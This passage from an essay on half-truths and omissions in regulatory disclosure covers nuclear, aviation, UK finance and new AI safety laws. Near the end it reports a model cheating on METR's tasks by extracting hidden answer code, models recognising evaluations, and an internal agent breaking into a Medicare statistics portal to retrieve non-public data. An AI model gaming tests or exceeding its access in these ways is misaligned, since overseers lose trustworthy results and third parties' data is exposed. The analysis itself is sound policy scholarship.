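None of these experiments involved regulators. The land sellers were students who met the buyer once, and most of the other participants in *Artful Paltering* were online workers playing for small sums. An aviation or drug official knows the subject, can demand documents and may deal with the same company for years, so the percentages above are a poor guide to how often a company could mislead an agency.

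Experts should be better at noticing what is missing from a submission, especially if they have seen many similar ones. But regulators may get little of the repeated feedback that made receivers more sceptical in the experiment by Jin and colleagues. A player in a game can soon learn what the other player was hiding, while an official may find out only years later, as the AEG did with MCAS, or never.

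A long relationship could discourage a company from misleading an agency, because a company that expects to return has more to lose if officials catch it. But it could also weaken oversight, since the officials may come to rely on the company's staff, as Klein relied on Forkner.

Expertise may be less useful against half-truths. The land sellers asked the right question, but most accepted an answer about the buyer's past as an answer about its plans. Trained officials might well notice such an evasion more often than students, as Chief Justice Burger expected Bronston's questioner to do, but only if they had asked a question.

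The experiments could also understate the danger. Rogers and colleagues note that they chose the half-truths themselves and always revealed the deception afterwards. In ordinary life, people can choose what to say and when to mislead, and they presumably mislead when they are unlikely to get caught. A company preparing its own submission has the same choice, and usually has much more time to make it.

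## Which rules make an incomplete submission a violation in itself?

Some regulators can punish an incomplete submission without proving fraud, because their rules make companies responsible for telling them enough. These rules help because an official who doesn't know that a fact is missing can't ask for it. It is also difficult to prove afterwards that someone hid a fact on purpose, as the prosecutors of Mark Forkner found.

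Three regimes more or less make an incomplete submission a violation in itself. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule *Completeness and accuracy of information* (1987), usually cited as 10 CFR 50.9, covers American nuclear plants. Section 105 of the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, covers airliners. The third regime is Principle 11 of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA).

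| | Nuclear: 10 CFR 50.9 | Aviation: section 105 | UK finance: Principle 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must disclose | Applicants and licence holders | Manufacturers seeking or holding approval for an airliner design | Firms the FCA regulates |
| What | Complete and accurate information, plus any fact they have identified as significant for safety | Details of automatic flight systems, dangerous failures and safety assessments, plus later changes | Anything the FCA would reasonably expect to know |
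| To whom | The NRC; significant safety facts go to the head of its regional office | The FAA's Administrator | The FCA, normally the firm's supervisors |
| By when | Two working days for significant safety facts | The FAA decides; it has proposed three business days for changes | No fixed deadline, but early |
| State of mind | None for incomplete information; for significant safety facts, the company must have identified the significance | Knowing violation, for a fine | Some fault, but no intent to mislead |
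| Penalty | Civil fines or loss of the licence | Up to $1 million per violation | A fine with no upper limit |

### The fault at North Anna

The nuclear rule followed a dispute over the North Anna power station in Virginia. The Virginia Electric and Power Company (VEPCO) applied to build reactors there, on a site with a geological fault. The Atomic Energy Act allowed the NRC to fine an applicant or revoke its permit for "any material false statement" in an application.

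According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *VEPCO at Fault* (1975), an NRC licensing board held VEPCO responsible for 12 false statements made between 1968 and 1973. It fined the company $60,000 as part of the most severe penalties the board had imposed in its 13 years. After further review within the agency, the commissioners reduced the count to seven false statements and the fine to $32,500.

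Nobody disputed that VEPCO had believed its statements or claimed that it had meant to deceive the NRC, but the commissioners held that this didn't matter to liability. They also held that information was material if a reasonable member of staff should consider it in doing his job, and that silence about an issue of major importance to a licensing decision could itself be a material false statement. The Fourth Circuit upheld the decision in full in *Virginia Electric and Power Company v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978).

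In a related proceeding, an appeal board inside the NRC found that the site was stable and that VEPCO could operate the plant there without undue risk, so the fault was not a reason to refuse the permits. VEPCO therefore paid a penalty for leaving out a fact that did not change the outcome. In *Harman*, the guardrail case, a similar finding defeated the claim. The nuclear test is easier for the government to meet, which is reasonable because the NRC wanted to decide for itself whether the fault was dangerous, not to recover money it would have paid anyway.

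The Justice Department recommended in May 1977 against prosecuting VEPCO under section 1001, the general law on lying to the federal government, for not disclosing the fault. The Fourth Circuit refused to look at this recommendation because it was irrelevant to the fine.

Calling silence a "false statement" stretches the meaning of the words, and a court today might hesitate to do it after the Supreme Court read "false" narrowly in *Thompson*. The 1987 rule avoids the problem by requiring information to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". The NRC has since added a rule with the same title, *Completeness and accuracy of information*, to Part 53 of its regulations, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

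The separate duty to report significant safety facts is weaker in one respect, because a company breaks it only if it has itself identified the fact as significant. This protects engineers from being judged in hindsight, but a company that never analyses a worrying result may have no duty to report it. The completeness requirement partly closes this gap, since a submission that leaves out the result may be incomplete even if the company didn't recognise its significance.

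### What Congress required after the 737 MAX

Section 105 lists five kinds of "safety critical information" that the FAA must require from manufacturers. Two closely describe MCAS. One covers systems that change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew, and the other covers handling problems that would break the rules if software didn't correct them. The remaining three are the details of autopilots and automatic throttles, failures with hazardous or catastrophic results, and safety assessments of the systems involved.

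The category for failures covers anything the manufacturer "anticipates or has concluded" would be hazardous or catastrophic. The 2012 simulator result that a Boeing pilot judged catastrophic would probably qualify, though Boeing might argue that one pilot's judgement in a simulator was not the company's conclusion.

In the same section, Congress also requires manufacturers to disclose new information, and any change in design or analysis, that would "materially alter" what they have already submitted.

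The FAA has to turn these requirements into working rules, and it proposed some in January 2024 in *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information*. An applicant would have to submit safety critical information within a year of applying or six months before the date it wants approval, whichever comes first. It would have three business days from discovery to report a material change. The FAA also proposed replacing "any" with "all" in the description of automatic systems, to make sure manufacturers provided "all, not just selected, information".

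Manufacturers of aircraft already in service would have 90 days to submit whatever they knew but had not submitted. They would not have to re-examine old designs or interview former employees. But the company would "know" a fact if a current manager or any employee involved in certification knew it. This is close to the rule in *Harrison*, where one employee's knowledge was enough.

The proposal had not become a final rule by March 2026, more than five years after the Act. In the meantime the FAA has relied on interim guidance. *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information by Applicants for Transport Category* (2023) expired on 19 November 2024, and the FAA did not issue a second notice of the same title until 17 March 2025. That notice expired a year later, a week before the FAA signed a third version on 24 March 2026.

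These notices do not have the force of law, as the FAA acknowledges in the latest one. It argues that manufacturers already submit the information under existing certification rules but may not label it as safety critical, so the notices explain how to identify it and keep it up to date. Labelling could help, because officials would at least have known where to look in Boeing's fragmented material on the MAX.

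The delay in issuing a final rule may weaken the penalties. Section 105 tells the Administrator to require disclosure, so a manufacturer could argue that it has little to violate until the Administrator does. Even with a final rule, a $1 million fine is small compared with what Boeing saved by avoiding simulator training. But each violation counts separately, and the FAA can still refuse or revoke approval of the design, which would cost a manufacturer far more than the fine.

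Individuals face less risk of liability. The FAA must revoke the certificate of an airline pilot who knowingly makes a false statement about safety critical information on a manufacturer's behalf, and it can also fine the pilot. After *Thompson*, a pilot who told only a half-truth would have a good argument that this provision did not apply.

### Would the pilot-training group be told?

As codified in the U.S. Code, Section 105 requires manufacturers to submit the information "to the Administrator" and does not name the Aircraft Evaluation Group or any other office. In effect, Congress treated the regulator as a single body, and the section does not guarantee that the information reaches a particular office.

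The FAA's proposal shares this weakness. Boeing's leaders approved the redesign of MCAS on Wednesday 30 March 2016, so a limit of three business days would have required a report by Monday 4 April, more than four months before the AEG provisionally chose Level B training. But Boeing could have met that deadline by reporting only to the airworthiness staff.

The proposal does address a different problem, which is that the FAA delegates its work to the manufacturer's own employees. New disclosures would have to go to the FAA itself. For aircraft already in service, however, the FAA would count information as submitted if the manufacturer had earlier given it to an organisation authorised to act for the agency. At a company like Boeing, that organisation is part of the company, so a fact could count as disclosed to the FAA even if it had never left the company.

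Other provisions make it more likely that the training staff will find out:

- Flight manuals must describe any automatic system of the kind the section covers, and what the crew should do if it fails. This would have been a strong reason to refuse Forkner's request to take MCAS out of the crew manual.
- The 2026 notice treats a change as material if it could affect an assumption about pilot training.
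- The same notice lists minimum training requirements, and the data behind the training report, among the documents that manufacturers should schedule for submission. It is addressed to the Aircraft Evaluation Division as well as to certification staff.

Each of these still depends on an official noticing that a change to the aircraft affects training and passing this information on, which nobody at the FAA did in 2016.

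### What a British regulator expects to hear

Principle 11 requires a firm to be open and cooperative with its regulators and to tell the FCA anything about itself of which the FCA "would reasonably expect notice". The FCA's guidance encourages firms to raise important plans before committing to them.

The Financial Services Authority (FSA), the FCA's predecessor, applied the same principle to the insurer Prudential's failure to mention a planned takeover. Prudential was planning to buy AIA, an Asian insurer, for about $35.5 billion. At a meeting on 12 February 2010, FSA supervisors asked about its strategy in Asia and its plans for raising capital. Prudential did not mention the deal, and the FSA found out only after the press reported it on 27 February.

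Prudential had considered telling the FSA but was worried about leaks. In March 2013 the FSA fined the group £30 million and publicly censured its chief executive, Tidjane Thiam. It did not accuse the company of breaking the rules deliberately or recklessly.

The FSA supervised Prudential's insurance business and also oversaw companies with shares listed in London, and it enforced a duty of openness in each role. The fine had two parts: £16 million for the insurance subsidiary under Principle 11, and £14 million for the parent company under a similar principle for listed companies.

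Because the supervisors had asked about Asia, Prudential's answers may also have been half-truths, depending on exactly what it said. Under Principle 11, the FSA had only to show that a regulator would reasonably expect to hear about a purchase that would transform the company, whether or not the answers were half-truths.

A standard this broad is hard to evade by careful wording, but it gives firms less warning of what they have to report. A $35.5 billion takeover clearly has to be reported, but a firm with an ambiguous complaint from one customer has to guess what its supervisor would want, and it is usually safest to report it.

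### The cost of telling regulators everything

Suppose a manufacturer makes 1,000 changes to an aircraft, ten of which affect pilots, and an official has time to study 50. If the company sends all 1,000 unsorted and the official picks 50 at random, he will find an average of 0.5 of the ten. If it sends only the 40 it considers material, and these include eight of the ten, he can study them all and find eight.

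The US Supreme Court worried about the same problem in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a case about what companies must tell shareholders before a vote. It warned that companies afraid of liability might "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information", so it held that a fact is material only if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. The NRC's test in the North Anna case is looser, since a conscientious engineer should consider many things in his job, and a company facing that test therefore has more reason to send everything.

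A materiality limit makes the company decide which information is important enough to submit. This is efficient because the company knows its own product best, but it also lets the company leave out what it would prefer the official not to see. A regulator can reduce this risk by keeping access to the full file while requiring the company to flag the important items, much as the FAA's notices do. If the company then leaves a serious change unflagged among hundreds of small ones, the official can ask why it didn't flag that change.

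In its 2026 notice, the FAA expects to be told about a design change once it is more likely than not to be made. It does not ask for speculative changes. Engineers consider many changes that they never make, and reporting all of them would waste time.

A more serious objection is that a company can be liable for an honest mistake. VEPCO believed what it told the NRC and was still fined. The Fourth Circuit took the company's honesty into account when it considered the size of the fine, and $32,500 was not much for a utility building a nuclear plant. The commissioners also cleared VEPCO on two charges about a consultant's opinion, because he sincerely held it and had investigated properly. Under that approach, an applicant is responsible for getting its facts right, but not for every expert judgement that later proves wrong.

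Knowledge requirements go further and excuse the honest company altogether. If liability depends on what the company has "identified" or "concluded", its lawyers may also advise engineers not to write down that a problem is serious, or may want to check every message to the regulator. Officials would then lose some of the informal conversations in which they often learn most. For the facts in a company's own submissions, a strict rule with small fines for honest mistakes seems better, because it gives the company a reason to check them. Large fines and personal penalties should require knowledge or recklessness.

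The actual size of these costs is unclear. The FAA forecast that its proposal would cost manufacturers very little, but it based this on the assumption that they already submit most of the information.

### Should the company or the agency pass it on?

A legislature that wants every affected office to know about a change can require the company to tell each of them, or require the agency to share what it receives.

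The company usually knows first, and it knows which offices it is dealing with. It can also be fined, whereas if an agency fails to pass on a report, there may be nobody to punish except the officials concerned, and the public bears the consequences. A rule that relied only on sharing within the agency would also have excused Boeing for the part of the failure it could most easily have prevented, since one email to Stacey Klein would have told the AEG what it needed to know.

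But a company can't be expected to know how an agency divides its work, especially when the agency reorganises. If it has to tell every office that might be affected, it will copy everything to everyone, and each office will receive more than it can read. The agency is better placed to build a shared file and decide who should see what. It can also connect reports from several companies, which no single company could do.

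British law uses both approaches. The FSA split in 2013 into the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers. A bank regulated by both owes each nearly identical duties of openness, so telling one does not excuse it from telling the other. Parliament also required the two regulators to coordinate and to seek information from each other where appropriate.

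A bank can easily identify two separate regulators, but it may not be able to identify the offices inside one agency as easily. A workable rule for those offices could require a company to correct any description it has given an office, with that same office, for as long as the office relies on it. The agency should be responsible for passing the correction on to its other offices.

The NRC's completeness requirement already comes close to the company's half of this rule, because it applies to all the information an applicant provides. Under the North Anna test, a court would ask what a reasonable staff member should consider in doing his job, and an official who sets pilot training has a different job from a flight-test engineer. If the FAA had had such a rule in January 2017, it could have judged Boeing's email asking the AEG to delete MCAS by what the email said, regardless of what the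 flight-test staff knew.

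## How do AI laws treat a safety statement that is true but incomplete?

Laws passed in California, New York and Illinois on the most powerful AI models prohibit misleading statements, which covers half-truths but not most pure omissions. None of them requires information to be "complete and accurate", as the nuclear rule does. The European Union's AI Act does penalise incomplete information, but mainly when a company supplies it in reply to an official's request.

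### One clause in three states

California's SB 53 applies to frontier developers, defined as anyone who trains a general-purpose AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* bars all frontier developers from making "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models, or about how they manage that risk. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and must not mislead anyone about whether they follow it.

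The full Act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The model would have to contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon such as a biological one, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or evading control. A company could tell a half-truth about smaller dangers without breaking this clause.

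The other two states use almost the same words. New York's are in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which the governor signed in December 2025 and amended in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* by the law firm Wiley. Illinois's are in section 10(f) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody could have broken either clause before then.

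Suppose a large developer runs five tests of whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. Four find nothing worrying, but in the fifth the model gives dangerous help. The developer lies if it announces that all five were clean. It tells a half-truth if it describes the four clean tests as its work on biological risk and leaves out the fifth. The clause covers both because it includes the words "or misleading", which the law in *Thompson* lacked. If the developer says nothing about biological risk, the clause doesn't apply, because there is no statement.

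An Attorney General does not have to prove that the developer knew it was misleading people. But the clause exempts a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The statement must meet both conditions, so an honest but careless one can still break the law. The employee who wrote the announcement might never have heard of the fifth test, like the paralegal who drafted Cruise's crash report. That employee would have acted in good faith, but it may not have been reasonable for the company to publish a safety claim without asking the people who ran the tests. None of the three laws specifies which side has to prove good faith.

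California's legislators added this exception while narrowing the bill, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. New York instead broadened its rule. The original RAISE Act barred developers from "knowingly" making false or materially misleading "statements or omissions" in documents they produced under it, according to the National Law Review. The amended clause drops "knowingly" and "omissions" and applies to any statement about catastrophic risk, including one in an interview. On balance, the change gave the Attorney General more power, because an omission that makes a statement misleading is still a violation.

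The penalties are small for companies of this size. In California a large developer can pay up to $1 million per violation, and in New York and Illinois up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York originally allowed $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. In each state, only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. Smaller frontier developers must also avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but none of the three laws sets a penalty for making one.

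Two undefined terms, "violation" and "materially", could affect these cases. The laws do not say whether a misleading report that stays online for a year is one violation or many. "Materially" is hard to apply to a published safety report because its readers make different decisions. A customer choosing a writing assistant may not care about the fifth test, but an official deciding whether to ask for more information would.

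### Silence and outdated statements

Some other bills and laws expressly mention omissions. A separate bill before the Illinois General Assembly would require some AI developers to certify that they have a suitable agreement with a federal agency, and would make it a violation "to omit a material fact" from the certificate. California's rules for lenders, in Public.Law's *CA Fin Code Section 22161*, also mention omissions, but only of information "necessary to make the statements not false, misleading, or deceptive". A statement that omits such information is a half-truth, so this wording probably adds little to the word "misleading".

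When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. If it leaves out a required summary, it has failed to publish a compliant document, which carries the same maximum penalty as making a misleading statement.

But the report only has to cover assessments the developer made under its own framework. If a researcher ran the fifth test out of curiosity, the developer could argue that the test did not belong in the report. The three laws set the topics a framework must address but let the developer decide most of the details, so it has some control over what it must later disclose. The developer would still be telling a half-truth if it described the other four tests in a way that implied there were no more.

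A reader could find a different objection in the discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong. If companies can be liable for misleading statements about catastrophic risk, they have a reason to say nothing about it. This is a fair concern about interviews and blog posts, which are voluntary. The exception for reasonable, honest statements reduces this concern, though a cautious lawyer may still advise an executive to avoid the topic. The concern is weaker for release reports, which large developers have to publish anyway.

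The laws are weakest on the duty to correct earlier statements. Suppose the developer publishes its report in March, when it has run only the four clean tests, and runs the fifth in May. The March report was honest and reasonable at the time, and none of the three laws expressly requires the developer to revise it. An Attorney General could argue that the developer repeats its claim every day it leaves the report on its website. But the laws prohibit making a misleading statement, and a court might decide that the developer made this one only once, in March.

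The developer's other duties might not require it to publish the May result until it releases a new model or a substantially modified version of the old one. It must publish any material change to its framework within 30 days, but a bad test result does not change the framework. It must also report a "critical safety incident", but that generally means someone has suffered harm or a model has deceived its developer outside a test designed to provoke deception. If the developer learns more after reporting an incident, it "may" file an amended report.

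In New York and Illinois, a large developer must file a statement of its names, addresses, owners and contacts, and can be penalized $1,000 for each day it leaves false information in that statement uncorrected. Neither state imposes a daily penalty for leaving an outdated safety claim in place.

### Incomplete answers in the EU

Under the EU's AI Act, the treatment of an incomplete statement depends on who receives it. Article 99(5) penalises companies for giving "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" to a national authority or a notified body in reply to a request, according to the amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A notified body is an independent organisation that checks whether certain AI products meet the Act's requirements. The maximum fine for a company is €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to activeMind.legal.

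Article 101 covers providers of general-purpose models, which the European Commission supervises through its AI Office. The Commission may fine a provider that "intentionally or negligently" fails to comply with a request for information or supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information", in the wording on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the maximum fine as 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

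When a company answers a regulator's question, the EU rules are broader than the American ones because they cover "incomplete" answers. If the Commission asks for every test of biological risk and the developer sends four of its five results, the answer is incomplete, whether or not it is misleading about the fifth. But if the Commission asks only about cyberattacks, the developer can leave out the biological test and still give a complete answer.

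Article 101 is slightly ambiguous about whether it covers information that nobody requested. It refers first to requests and then, after a comma, to the supply of incomplete information. Both parts most naturally concern requests, but the Commission could argue that the second also covers information a provider volunteers. This argument would fail under Article 99(5), which is limited to information supplied "in reply to a request".

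| | California, New York and Illinois | EU, Article 99(5) | EU, Article 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | Yes | Yes, in reply to a request | Yes, at least in reply to a request |
| Half-truth | Yes | Yes, in reply to a request | Yes, at least in reply to a request |
| Pure omission | No, though leaving out a required item can be a separate violation | Yes, if the request called for the fact | Yes, if the request called for the fact |
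| Failure to correct | Not expressly | Not expressly | Not expressly |
| State of mind | No knowledge required, but honest and reasonable statements are exempt | None stated in the paragraph | Intention or negligence |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation in California; $1 million, then $3 million, in the other two | €7.5 million or 1% of turnover | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |

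For a company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion, 3% is €300 million and 1% is €100 million. The company could therefore face a fine three times as large for telling the Commission a half-truth as for telling a national authority the same one, and either fine would be far larger than the American penalties.

Neither European provision specifies what happens when a correct answer later becomes wrong. Officials can ask again. Article 101 also lets the Commission fine a provider for breaking the Act's other rules, which could include a rule on keeping documents up to date.

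### Redactions

A developer may have a good reason to withhold the result of the fifth test, because publishing the details could help someone make a weapon. SB 53 allows developers to redact published documents when necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must "describe the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. New York and Illinois have the same rule.

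This produces a stated redaction, which is an omission that the developer announces and gives a reason for in the document. The developer might write that it ran a fifth test and is withholding the result to protect public safety. Readers then know that the four published results are not the full set. In Grice's terms, the developer has cancelled the implicature that there was nothing else to report.

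The redaction also removes the doubt that Dye described, because an official who reads about a withheld result knows it exists. The official can ask to see it, and the company should still have it five years later. An ordinary reader learns much less and may wrongly guess that the fifth result was good, but still knows that a result was withheld.

A redaction can mislead even when the developer discloses it. The developer might say it has removed "technical details" when it has removed the finding that the model gave dangerous help. It might cite public safety when its real worry is embarrassment. The text left visible can mislead too. If the developer writes that "testing supported our decision to release the model" and redacts the rest of the paragraph, the reader will assume the hidden part agrees.

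Marking some gaps and not others may be worse than marking none, because a reader who sees three labelled redactions will reasonably assume that the developer has labelled every gap, just as the buyer in *Junius* assumed that the list of streets was complete.

Developers can also leave things out more easily by summarising, because the three laws require only summaries of risk assessments. A developer that drops an awkward detail from a summary can say that it was summarising, not redacting, so it had no need to mark the omission or keep the detail for five years. It would then be liable only if the summary was misleading or left out so much that it no longer counted as a summary of the results.

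Illinois partly addresses this problem by requiring each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act, along with any other materials it reasonably needs, so it could compare a summary with the test results behind it. But the Act entitles state officials only to a redacted copy of the audit report, so the auditor may know more about the developer than the state does.

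### Who receives what

In all three states, the public gets a developer's framework and release reports, while a state office gets confidential summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from the developer's internal use of its own models.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the confidential summaries | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
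| May that office pass the summaries to other agencies? | The Act does not expressly allow it | Yes, at its discretion | The Act does not expressly allow it |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | The same new office | The same agency and the Attorney General |
| May the recipients pass incident reports on? | Yes, to the legislature, governor, federal government and appropriate state agencies | Yes, to other governmental entities | Yes, to the same kinds of recipient as in California |

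An earlier version of SB 53 would have made the internal-use assessments public. According to a California Legislature analysis, an amendment replaced this requirement with the confidential summaries. Under the final Act's reasoning, such material could threaten public safety if it got out. This is a sensible reason for secrecy, but the secrecy means a developer tells the state things it does not tell the public, and the public cannot compare the two accounts. All three states exempt the summaries from their public-records laws.

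The Office of Emergency Services can make that comparison because it can read both the public reports and the confidential summaries. But only the Attorney General can sue a developer for misleading the public. SB 53's list of what the office may pass on does not include the summaries. The Act also limits access to "personnel with a specific need to know". A lawyer deciding whether to sue may well have such a need, but the Act does not clearly allow the office to send her the summaries. New York avoids this difficulty by telling its office to consider sending them to the Attorney General.

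None of the three laws requires a developer to give anything to the government institutes that test AI models, such as the UK's AI Security Institute or the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US. Giving an institute access to a model mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it, so it does not require the developer to publish a release report. But the ban on misleading statements applies whoever the audience is, so a developer that told an institute about the four clean tests and concealed the fifth could break it.

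The public may hear about an institute's work only from the developer, which must summarise the extent to which outside evaluators took part. If the developer reports that an institute tested the model but omits that the institute saw only an early version, it tells the public a half-truth, although the institute knew what it had tested.

### Must the accounts agree?

Unlike the US patent office, the three state laws do not require a developer to give every recipient a consistent account. Each statement must not be misleading on its own, but two accounts can properly differ if they answer different questions. For example, a developer might tell California that its staff's use of a model creates a serious risk, and tell the public that the restricted version it is selling does not. Both statements could be true, because the staff may use the model without the restrictions.

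New York comes closest to a consistency rule, but only for incidents. All three states may let developers satisfy their incident-reporting rules by following equivalent federal ones. A developer using this option in New York must send the state a copy of each federal incident report when it sends the original, so it cannot give either government a milder version. California and Illinois do not require a copy, so they might receive no report from a developer that follows the federal rules.

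If no official compares the accounts, an employee may be the person most likely to notice a contradiction. All three laws leave it to the state's Attorney General to bring a case. In California and Illinois, staff who assess or manage critical safety risks can report violations directly to the Attorney General, and developers are not allowed to punish them for a report they have reasonable cause to believe. The researcher who ran the fifth test could therefore tell the Attorney General about it even if no state official had known to ask.

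## Which partial AI safety disclosures would count as deceptive?

An attorney general who gets a tip like that still has to decide whether the developer misled anyone or only withheld information. As with Boeing, she can ask what the company said and implied, whether the missing fact could have changed a decision, and who knew about it or was told.

Test results need particular care because an AI model's scores can vary widely depending on which version the testers used, how many attempts it had and what they counted as a success. The developers in the first two examples are hypothetical, but the figures are real, and the organisations that produced them disclosed the differences themselves.

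### An older version's result

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. One test, called The Last Ones, uses a simulated company network. A complete attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

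AISI then received a newer version of the same model, which finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. In 3 of 10 attempts, the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a second simulation that the earlier version had never completed. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported these results in May and noted that estimates can change even when no new model is released.

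Suppose a developer has the same two sets of results for its own model and is releasing the newer version. In its release report, the developer writes that "our model" finished a simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts in outside testing.

The sentence is true of the older version. But readers will reasonably assume that a release report describes the model on release, and that the developer would have mentioned a worse result if it had one. Both assumptions are wrong, so the sentence is a half-truth.

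The developer might reply that the difference is immaterial. With only ten attempts each, two equally capable versions would differ by at least this much about 37% of the time (using Fisher's exact test, a standard calculation for small samples). An attacker can also try more than once. If attempts are independent, an attacker who makes five has an 83% chance of at least one success with the older version and a 99% chance with the newer one. An official who restricts any model that can finish the attack would restrict both.

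This reply fails if the official restricts only models that succeed more than half the time, because the two results fall on opposite sides of that limit. It also leaves out Cooling Tower, which focuses on systems that run industrial equipment. A power station operator might care more about that result than about the change from three successes to six.

The classification could change with the timing and the audience. If the developer published its report before anyone had tested the newer version, the report was accurate when made, and the developer's fault was failing to correct it later. If the developer gave the new results to AISI but sent only the old ones to a state office, it disclosed selectively, because the state office might never learn of the new results from AISI. The developer could avoid both problems by adding that the testers had used an earlier version and that a newer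 one had done better.

### One estimate out of three

METR, a research non-profit, estimates an AI model's "50% time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) had difficulty estimating this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

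METR therefore published three estimates, depending on how it treated the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% confidence interval | Compared with Mythos Preview (at least 16 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Lower |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Much higher, but very uncertain |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given | Far higher |

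The Decoder, a technology news site, made the comparison with Mythos Preview and noted that only five of METR's 228 tasks were designed to last 16 hours or more. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* put the lowest estimate about level with that of another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR did not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

Suppose a developer with these results tells a safety regulator only that METR estimated its model's time horizon at 11.3 hours. The developer can say that it used METR's own standard method, but the regulator will probably infer that METR trusts the number and that the model ranks below Mythos Preview. The developer has told a half-truth because it left out the cheating, the other two estimates and METR's warning.

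It could tell investors the opposite half-truth by reporting only that METR's estimate exceeded 270 hours. Each figure would suit the audience that received it, as Belcher's two accounts of the same pH range did. Neither audience would be likely to discover the problem from its own copy.

Whether the omission is material depends on what the recipient has to decide. METR concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, and it did not believe the model had reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. A regulator asking only about that threshold might reach the same answer whichever estimate it saw. An agency deciding whether to let the model write software unsupervised would want to know about the cheating, even if it had no interest in time horizons.

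METR's report was public, so a regulator could have looked it up. That makes the developer's half-truth less likely to work, but no less misleading. If the regulator had already read the report, the developer would have a better defence, because nobody would have formed a false belief.

### What else can a score leave out?

A developer may report results only for a model with its safeguards switched on. Those results are useful to a customer who will use the same version, but they show much less about what the developer's own staff, or an attacker who gets round the safeguards, could make the model do. METR had access to both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a version OpenAI called "railfree". A developer could mislead readers by presenting a public model's refusals as its evidence on cyberattacks while running a less restricted model internally.

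The number of attempts run and reported can make a model look more or less capable than it is. A developer could truthfully describe the 3-in-10 result by saying that the model "failed in most attempts", while a company selling defensive software could truthfully say that the model "took over a corporate network". If AISI had stopped after one attempt, a model with a 30% success rate would have had a 70% chance of looking incapable.

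Testers also limit how much text a model can process while it works. AISI capped its shorter cyber tasks at 2.5 million tokens (small pieces of text) and acknowledged that this cap understates what models can do. GPT-5.5, another OpenAI model, reliably solved five of the six longest tasks under the cap, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed it. A developer that reported the sixth task as a limit on the model's ability, without mentioning the cap, would be telling a half-truth.

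Some omissions make a model look more dangerous than the evidence supports. AISI tested Mythos Preview on simulated networks with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system, so anyone who quotes the results as if they applied to such a system leaves out an important condition.

Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model recognised that it was being tested, because the model may behave differently elsewhere. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation. A developer that saw similar signs but reported only that its model "showed no dangerous behaviour in testing" would leave out a reason to doubt that result. The developer would have to mention the signs, but would not have to prove that the model was pretending.

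Even describing a report as "independent" can be incomplete if the developer had to approve it. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its report. METR understood the review to cover confidential information, and said it had not changed its conclusions or tone because of it. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that rested on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A developer that advertised such a report as independent without this qualification would give it more authority than the testers had claimed.

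### Twenty-nine days before Australia heard

OpenAI was late to disclose a data breach to Australia. In June 2026, one of its internal agents (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) was researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which reconstructed the events from emails and messages tabled in parliament.

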